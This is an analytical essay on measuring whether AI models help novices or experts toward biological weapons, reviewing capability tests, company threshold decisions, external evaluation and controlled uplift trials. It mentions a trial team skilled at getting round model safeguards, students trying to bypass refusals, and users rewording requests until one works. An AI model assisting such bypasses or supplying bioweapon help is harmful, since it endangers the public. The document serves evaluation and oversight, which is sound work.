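To help a novice through difficult laboratory work, a model needs to know a good deal of biology, just as a person would. A model that clearly lacks this knowledge probably can't give much help, so a low score can serve as rule-out evidence. A high score can't establish uplift, because a model that has the knowledge may still be unable to help a novice, for the reasons above.

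The method from the previous section shows the size of the difference. Suppose again that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives novices real uplift, and that a model which gives uplift would pass a careful test 95% of the time, while one which doesn't would pass 60% of the time. These numbers are also illustrative. The second column of results shows the effect of careless testing that fails to bring out the model's ability 30% of the time, so that the model fails regardless of its ability.

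| Result | A 20% belief after a careful test | A 20% belief after a careless test |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 28% | 28% |
| The model fails | 3% | 13% |

A model's failure on a careful test is very reassuring, but after a failure on a careless test, officials should still think there is about a one in eight chance of real uplift. Götting, like Vaccaro and colleagues, worries more about missing real uplift in this way than about a false alarm. Officials should therefore direct most of their questions about elicitation to companies that report low scores, because a company that reports a high score has already conceded that its model has the knowledge.

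None of this helps once every new model passes, whether or not the model gives uplift. A score well below the experts' on the Virology Capabilities Test could once have reassured officials about a model. No leading model scores that low now, and the test is no better at showing uplift than it was before.

### What companies did when they could no longer rule the danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons or other weapons capable of mass harm. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In the announcement, which Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling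 out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

This reversed the usual burden of proof. OpenAI did the same when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. It treated the product as having "High" biological capability, its label for models that could meaningfully help novices cause known kinds of severe harm, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do so.

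Ho and Berg concluded that the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. These judgements can both be right, because the tests left the danger plausible and Anthropic was not deciding whether to withhold the model. The same results would have been a much weaker argument for a ban.

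If a company relies on old tests to rule out the danger, a reversed burden of proof will make a provisional measure permanent by default, because new models will keep passing the warning thresholds on those tests. OpenAI handles this problem better than most. Astra passed the warning threshold on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI thinks may no longer be informative, so the company rated the model High as a precaution. It added that controlled trials in a wet lab might eventually change that conclusion, so officials at least know what kind of evidence could reverse it.

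Companies also respond differently to high scores. Beam's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is close to Astra's, though on a different set of questions, and Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited". OpenAI asks whether a model could meaningfully help a novice, while Reflection asks whether releasing Beam adds materially to the danger from comparable models that people can already download. By Reflection's standard, a series of equally capable models could each receive a low rating, because each adds little to the one before. An official who sees only the ratings would conclude that Beam has much less knowledge of dangerous biology than Astra, which the scores don't support.

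Companies still use test evidence to rule out greater dangers. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not reach the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI has a similar threshold for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this threshold. Three of the tests are new and rely on unpublished experimental data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But OpenAI admits that it had difficulty setting the passing scores for the new tests. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so its conclusion that Astra is below the threshold depends on their judgement as well as on the model's results.

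Anthropic has also changed how it uses such thresholds. Since February 2026, its policy has put less weight on whether a test rules a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the company's April 2026 report on an earlier Mythos model. This may suit the evidence better, since no single test is now decisive. But it makes the company harder to hold to account, because outsiders can check a score against a threshold much more easily than an overall judgement.

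A commenter on Götting's essay concluded that if one model gives people uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, so the question for each new model is whether its safeguards work. Tests can still help answer that. SecureBio has a set of 542 requests, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. After its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refused more than 90% of the high-risk requests. These figures are direct evidence about the disclosure claim, and a company can act on them. But they come from a fixed list, and a determined user would keep rewording a request until something worked.

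### Evidence that officials cannot see

Testers have good reasons to keep their questions secret. A realistic test of dangerous knowledge is close to a list of the problems an attacker would have to solve, and published questions may end up in training data. Götting acknowledges that a test becomes harder to publish as it gets closer to the real danger. Officials can easily inspect a quiz on textbook biology, but they would learn very little from it.

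Companies also leave out details that wouldn't reveal the test questions. Ho and Berg looked at Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's report said that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk, and that people with only the internet scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, but the report did not give the range of scores, which no attacker could have used. Anthropic was still the most open of the eight companies, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any.

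Companies also have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. A worrying result can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so a company has a reason to test lightly or report selectively. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. The decisions of 2025 show that AI companies do sometimes publish conclusions that go against their commercial interests. But an official can't tell from a published conclusion what else a company found.

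STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, would close some of these gaps. It asks a company to report:

- what danger the test is relevant to, with an example question and answer
- how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers
- exactly which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its ability
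- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is
- who the human experts were, and how their test differed from the model's
- what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed.

The request about timing is unusual and useful, because even a careful test helps little if the results arrive just before a launch. A government AI safety institute could be the independent body that vouches for sensitive details. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly while using a test that had little to do with real attacks.

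Somebody outside the company therefore has to do some of the testing. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. In 2026 it gave SecureBio considerable access to its models. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off the model's biological filters and supplied a version without the usual training to refuse. It suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio also tested similar versions of Astra before its release.

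SecureBio's results are still less independent of OpenAI's than they look. OpenAI's own virology test uses SecureBio's questions, so comparing the two results for Astra can confirm that each organisation ran the test properly, but not that the test measures the right thing. Two SecureBio employees also helped write STREAM. SecureBio publishes the rules it follows as an outside evaluator, which build on a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Officials would get a stronger check from a second evaluator who wrote different questions and had no part in writing the first set.

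Access is also of limited use if the evaluator can't speak freely. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was under a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to do software work. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything.

Evaluators can get better terms, as METR did in other work in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which concerned AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material from Anthropic and still concluded that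 the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Neither report was about biology, but evaluators of biological risk could work on the same terms.

Outside evaluators also need to see whether a company applies the safeguards it announces. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the first 11 months of the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The public learned of this because Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed it in its own risk report.

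Much of this access still depended on goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that no durable system exists for evaluating the most advanced models before release. It describes how Anthropic chose to give some companies and government agencies early access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and how officials had to improvise when the company released a related model to the public two months later.

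### What an official could reasonably ask for

An official shouldn't ask a company to prove uplift with a model test, because no score can do that. For the same reason, a company shouldn't be able to cite its tests as proof that a model is safe when every comparable model passes them. Officials could reasonably ask for four things:

- **A threshold set in advance.** The company says before testing what score would rule the danger out, and what it will do if the model scores higher.
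- **Results without safeguards.** The company tests a version that doesn't refuse, as well as the version it plans to release, and describes how hard it tried to bring out the model's ability.
- **An outside evaluator with its own secret questions.** The evaluator has enough time to use them, and the official can ask it about details that nobody should publish.
- **Freedom to publish.** The company may remove hazardous details and trade secrets from the evaluator's report, but can't veto its conclusions, and the evaluator says whether anything important is missing.

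These requests would cost far less than a controlled trial, and companies have already met most of them for at least one model. An official would learn from the results whether a model has dangerous knowledge and how readily it discloses that knowledge.

To learn more than that from tests, researchers need to connect the scores to what people achieve with a model. Götting suggests searching a trial's records for points where the AI helped participants or misled them, and writing test questions about those points. If a newer model correctly answered questions that an older one had got wrong, that would be some reason to expect better results from its users. One commenter warned that this would take a lot of assumptions and probably wouldn't give a clear answer. But if it worked even roughly, researchers could use a few expensive trials to interpret many cheap tests. Götting thinks only one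 trial so far, which Hong and colleagues ran for Active Site, has been large enough to start from.

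## What have trials against an internet-only baseline found?

Few controlled trials on biological risk are public, and their results look inconsistent. In 2023, language models made no clear difference to the attack plans that teams of researchers wrote. In 2025, models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer tasks, but made no clear difference to whether novices could complete a series of laboratory tasks.

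### Attack plans on paper

RAND published its planning study in January 2024, a month after Casagrande described it to the Senate forum. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report the study in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played fictional attackers, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model, which RAND has not named. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

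Eight specialists, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They judged the biology separately from the operations (the practical side of carrying out the attack), and the researchers combined the two scores. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (p = 0.64), so the study gives no reason to think the models made the plans better or worse. No team's plan scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory.

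The senators had heard something different:

| Part of the plan | What Casagrande reported in December 2023 | What Mouton and colleagues published in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Teams with a model did "significantly better" | 3.38 with a model, 3.06 without; not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Biology | No significant difference | 3.38 with a model, 4.13 without; not significant (p = 0.37) |

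The two accounts agree on biology but disagree on operations. In the published figures, the teams with a model were ahead on operations by only about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. The main text of the published study doesn't explain the change. Casagrande may have used scores that the specialists gave before they met to discuss the plans, or he may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense. He told the senators that the finding was preliminary because few teams had taken part, and the claim that a model helped with operations held up for only a month. An official who hears a preliminary result can at least ask how many teams took part and how often chance would produce the same gap.

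RAND then overstated the result in the other direction when it wrote in its newsletter for policymakers, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Mouton and colleagues were more careful, writing at the end of their study that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a similar line in RAND's press release went too far, since the study had tested only whether people could write a plan. He had the same worry about a trial OpenAI published that winter, which tested whether people could find information.

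The study was also too small to support the newsletter's claim. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22. Their figures imply a 95% interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale is still a plan with multiple flaws.

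With so few teams, who was on each one mattered a great deal. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and the researchers suspected that it had underperformed. RAND also gave a model to three extra teams outside the main comparison. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards, came first. But only four specialists scored its plan, without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's biology score also came mostly from its members' careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

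One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it mostly went back to searching the web. The study therefore partly measured the safeguards of summer 2023. It did not include a model without safeguards, so it provides little evidence of what attackers could have done with one.

### Written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the largest effect of any of these trials. Researchers at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI released it in February 2026. The novices worked through eight sets of problems, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI could switch between several leading models from mid-2025.

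Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, so the uplift ratio U is about 3.5. This is a big effect, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures, and it overstates the change in accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and the higher score is above the average virologist's.

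It is less clear what the effect means, because answering multiple-choice questions is different from carrying out an attack. Many of the problems also came from tests that researchers had written for models, and a participant could do well by copying a model's answer. On most of the tests, the best model scored higher on its own than the novices did with its help, so the trial largely measured how much of a model's score is preserved when a person uses it to answer. That is still useful to know, because very little was preserved in the health trial by Bean and colleagues. In the novice trial, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, which also bears on the disclosure claim.

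The exception among the eight sets was a long design problem, on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The organisers had given everybody the published paper on which the problem was based. They suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because finding and recognising the right paper would otherwise have been much of the work. If so, AI helped mainly by getting people to the right source, which a good librarian might also have done. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from only one problem and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

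The design has weaknesses that the narrow-looking interval doesn't reflect. The most important is that the same ten people, all from outside the sciences, answered six of the eight question sets (all but the programming and design problems), so those results depend on how these ten people use AI. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so each served as their own comparison, but the researchers set the order instead of randomising it. The participants also knew when they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online.

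### Work in a real laboratory

Participants can't complete laboratory work by copying down an answer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done this kind of work. The participants attempted a common but complicated three-day task with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model.

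Three of the five people with AI finished the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical analysis confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product.

This result suggests uplift, but ten participants are too few to tell whether AI helped. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished at the first attempt anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

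This led Romero-Severson and colleagues to argue, unusually, that tests of statistical significance don't suit studies of uplift, because people and circumstances vary too much. They think researchers should instead observe closely how people use the models and where the help fails. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Observations like this can help companies design safeguards and help researchers write better model tests. But they are a poor substitute for counting successes when an official wants to know whether the risk has gone up, because a striking story about five people has much the same weakness as a demonstration.

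They also advise researchers to choose a task that few people can complete without AI, because a trial can't reveal uplift if the comparison group succeeds anyway. The Active Site trial's task turned out to be that hard, though its organisers had not expected it.

Hong and colleagues ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the web, and 76 to work with the web alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry failed tasks as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters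 for dangerous requests turned off.

The trial's result is harder to dispute because the trial was preregistered and blinded. The researchers recorded in advance that they would measure how many people completed all three core tasks. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who judged them did not know whether AI had played a part. The researchers later changed their statistical test and lowered the pass mark for one task, but they made both changes before they knew who had been in which group. Some of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board and a say in some aspects of the design, but no authority over the design.

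Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio, or U, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Most of the specialists and forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected AI to help more (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

Other results from the trial are more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and usually got further through the steps within a task. On one core task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference is statistically significant. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for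 the number of comparisons, so one significant result isn't surprising.

After the trial, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned, combining the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. This let them use the many successes at single tasks as well as the nine people who finished the whole sequence. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical laboratory task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. The interval's upper limit is the same as the one for the whole sequence, but this estimate is for a single task. It is probably the best single guess at how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory, but because the analysis was unplanned, it is much weaker evidence than a planned result of the same size would have been.

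Earlier hands-on trials were much smaller or shorter. Hong and colleagues mention those by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as the Los Alamos pilot.

### How much the null result rules out

Whether officials can fairly summarize the Active Site result as "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" depends on the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

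When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed from pilot runs that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. If so, about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference 90% of the time. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet-only group completed them.

With about 76 people in each group and a baseline success rate of 6.6%, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had roughly tripled the success rate, to about 20%. (This is for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for improvement and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The exact test that the researchers used needs slightly more than 20%.) The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of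 detecting the effect.

Detecting smaller effects would have required a much bigger trial. By the same kind of calculation, it takes about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6%, and about 1,300 in each for a 1.4-fold improvement like the pooled estimate.

Despite its low power, the trial is still informative because it would probably have detected a large enough effect. The table applies the likelihood ratio from the discussion of demonstrations to the counts of four and five successes. The official in this example initially gives a 20% chance to an effect of the stated size and an 80% chance to no effect.

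| True effect of AI on completing the core tasks | Approximate chance that the trial would have detected it | How much better "no effect" fits the actual counts | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the success rate, to 13% | 40% | 2.6 times | 9% |
| Triples it, to 20% | 80% | 7 times | 3% |
| Multiplies it by five, to 33% | More than 99% | 39 times | Less than 1% |

So the trial is strong evidence against a fivefold effect, good evidence against a tripling and fairly weak evidence against a doubling. The 95% interval includes 2 but excludes 3 and 5. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, so the models of mid-2025 clearly did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks.

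Active Site says in its summary that the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect, and that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. That is a fair reading, but by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, a finding that AI is safe requires a limit on the size of the effect, set in advance. Nobody had set one for this trial, which would have met a limit of a tripling but not a doubling. An official who wants to use the next trial as reassurance should choose the limit before the results arrive.

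### Whether the participants resembled attackers

A trial's results describe only the people who took part, even if its statistics are perfect. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates paid an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that future studies should look at realistic attackers in realistic scenarios. Someone determined to do harm might work longer hours, persist after a failure that would discourage a student, and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

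Both groups were paid, so wages can't have biased the comparison between them. The participants were also fairly committed, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average. The objection matters only if strong motivation changes how much people gain from AI, and it isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower that gain. A determined person might persist and get more out of a model, or might manage with textbooks and need the model less. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that a truly representative group is probably impossible to recruit, and that students are likely to be highly motivated and used to AI. They suggest that researchers record who took part in enough detail for others to judge how representative the group was.

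In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and presented the tasks as separate exercises. The success rates of 5% and 7% are therefore useful only for comparing the two groups, not for estimating how often a novice attacker would succeed.

A more serious objection is that the participants may not have been good at using AI. Everyone had only four hours of training in it before the trial. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images, and some people hardly used the models. Over the course of the trial, the people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

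Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, takes this objection seriously. He writes for METR that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, so they may understate what people could achieve with more practice or with tools that others later build around the model. The computer-task trial also suggests this, since its novices often did worse than the models they consulted.

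However, some evidence suggests that participants' skill with the models may not have mattered much. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the only task where enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. The models also often gave bad advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. More skilful users would have caught some of those mistakes, but they couldn't have got a correct answer from a model that didn't have one. Adding a third group with several weeks of intensive training in using AI would test how much skill matters, and would be more useful to officials than further debate about whether students resemble terrorists.

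### What "internet only" means now

These trials need a comparison group that actually works without AI, which is getting harder to arrange. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked both these summaries and the models themselves. Participants in the computer-task trial were told to use a search setting that leaves the summaries out. Neither method removes web pages written with a language model. Participants can also use AI when nobody is watching. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet-only group said they had occasionally done so, though excluding them didn't change the trial's conclusions.

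If organisers stopped blocking AI summaries, the comparison group would also get some help from AI, so the measured difference between the groups would probably shrink. An official might take that as good news, even though the danger could have grown.

The right comparison group depends on what the official has to decide. To measure how much language models as a whole have added to the risk, a trial should compare AI users with people who have the internet but no AI, even though that version of the internet no longer exists for most of the public. For a decision on whether one more model should go on sale, it is better to compare its users with people who use the models already available. Reflection judged its Beam model against existing models, but that kind of comparison, in a trial or elsewhere, misses the combined effect of many small additions to the risk. A trial could include both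 comparison groups and report both differences.

Later researchers can also use Active Site's results for comparison. Before the trial, specialists disagreed widely about how well novices would do without AI. The trial measured this for each task in the summer of 2025. If later researchers use the same tasks and recruit similar people, they can check whether their internet-only group does better than the 2025 one. If it does, AI may have helped that group.

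### Results that go out of date

Righetti counts four new leading models that AI companies released while the Active Site trial was running. The organisers gave participants two of them as they came out, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, which left little time to benefit from either. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. An official reading them at the end of 2026 is reading about models more than a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give more accurate advice on the same work. RAND's result came from models of summer 2023 and is now only of historical interest.

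If a trial finds that a model gives people substantial help, a better model will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards are much stronger. The large effect on computer tasks is therefore likely to hold for newer models. A finding of no effect is less likely to hold, because a better model may well help. Null results become less reassuring with each new generation of models, so anyone who quotes one should always give its date.

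In a proposal published by METR, Righetti accepts that companies don't have time to run a trial before each release. He suggests that they keep using model tests for every release, and that somebody run large trials alongside them, perhaps twice a year, to check whether people are still interpreting the tests correctly. One trial could cover several models at once.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Two trials a year at that price would cost about $4 million, which a government or a group of AI companies could easily afford. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Trials aren't always more expensive than question sets, either. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, another well-known set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than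 money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, though Righetti expects later trials to be quicker now that the team has worked out how to do it. As a senior author, he has an interest in seeing more trials like his own, but he is open about their limits and thinks officials should treat them as only one part of the evidence.

Even two trials a year would leave gaps. If a company released a model just after one trial had started, the model might not be tested until the next, up to six months later. If the analysis then took another six months, as it did for Active Site, officials would get the results up to a year after the model's release. Righetti considers this tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. He says the proposal does not work for irreversible releases, such as when a developer lets people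 download the model. For those models, a trial would have to come before the release to be useful.

No repeat of the Active Site trial appears to have been published by early December 2026, ten months after its results came out and more than a year after it ended. On Righetti's schedule, there would have been at least two repeats by then.

He also thinks that companies should not wait for trial results before developing safeguards. The filters that now block dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and companies improve them by using them and seeing where they fail or block harmless questions. A company that started work only after a trial had found a large effect would have to withdraw its model or keep selling it for months while knowing it was dangerous.

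## Should officials ask about novices or experts?

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial for Active Site tested novices, as did *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A novice who wanted to carry out a biological attack would have nearly everything to learn, so a model would have to help a lot to make any difference. A trained biologist might lack only one skill or a few months of reading, so a little help could matter more. But there are far fewer biologists than novices, and hardly anyone in either group wants to hurt people.

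### How either group could account for most of the risk

The number of attacks that a model adds in any group can be written as:

extra successful attacks = people in the group × share who would try × (chance of success with AI − chance without it)

Suppose a country has 100 million people with no laboratory training and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. An untrained attacker succeeds one time in 100,000, and a trained one succeeds one time in 100. (These numbers are invented.) Without AI, the two groups are equally dangerous, because the untrained group is 1,000 times larger but each of its attackers is 1,000 times less likely to succeed.

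Now suppose that a model multiplies the untrained attackers' chance of success by five and the trained attackers' chance by only 1.5.

| Assumptions | Extra attacks by untrained people | Extra attacks by trained people | Who adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.004 | 0.0005 | Untrained, 8 to 1 |
| Trained people are 20 times as likely to try | 0.004 | 0.01 | Trained, 2.5 to 1 |
| Untrained attackers start with a chance of one in 10 million | 0.00004 | 0.0005 | Trained, 12.5 to 1 |

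The uplift is the same in every row, but the answer changes with the number of people who would try and their chance of succeeding without AI. No trial measures either, because researchers can't find out from volunteers how many people would commit mass murder, and the success rate on harmless laboratory tasks doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

Past cases offer limited evidence about who is likely to attempt a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had people with graduate training in its biological programme, and the FBI concluded that a US biodefence scientist sent the contaminated letters that killed five people in 2001. This suggests that trained people are over-represented among those who try. But these are only two cases, and the difficulties that AI is supposed to remove may have deterred untrained people.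 Aum's biological attacks also failed, so some training was not enough.

The formula also treats all attacks as equally harmful. Anthropic separates novices from experts partly because it expects them to do different amounts of damage. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known weapons. A second threshold applies to models that help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

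### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the questions, and its graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

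GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and people with the model were no faster.

In OpenAI's study, AI improved experts' accuracy about three times as much as students', but the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups. If OpenAI had given some of the experts the ordinary version, officials could have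 seen how much of the gap was due to training and how much to the missing safeguards.

People also disagreed about whether the trial had found any effect. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift", while a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The disagreement depends partly on the number of comparisons. Two groups, five tasks and five measures allow 50 comparisons, and a few would probably look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If the company counted all 50, a result had to be strong enough that chance would produce it only once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 20.

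In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else. The correction for multiple comparisons is right for someone who searches 50 results for anything interesting, but too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the model made answers more accurate overall, which is arguably what an official would ask. Researchers still have to choose that question before they see the data. Otherwise, they can pick whichever question gives the answer they want.

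The correction also made it easier to miss a real effect. With 25 people on each side, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). At the once-in-1,000 threshold, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI warned that the trial could detect only very large effects and, like Vaccaro and colleagues, worried more about false negatives than false positives. The result is best read as weak evidence that a model that is now very old gave a small benefit.

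Nobody knew whether a gain of 0.88 points would matter in practice. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with the model, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks are still rare, it inferred that attackers more likely lacked laboratory access and expertise. Experts already have both, which is a reason to worry about them more, but AI may also give them less uplift because they could have found much of the same information without it.

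### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has since run smaller trials on a harder task. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial that asked people with PhD-level training to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult piece of virology. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal.

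The Opus 4.5 trial, with 10 people using the model and 11 working without it, was far too small to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from a ratio of 2. The published figures imply that the ratio would have passed 2 if the assisted group's average score had been 0.678 instead of 0.668. The trend across trials is more informative. Earlier trials found ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.82 for Claude Opus 4. But people in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days for the task, compared with two for Opus 4, so the extra time may explain some of their higher scores.

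Anthropic compared 12 people who used Mythos Preview with six who had only the internet. The people with the model wrote significantly better plans, but they still made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail, and nobody produced a complete plan.

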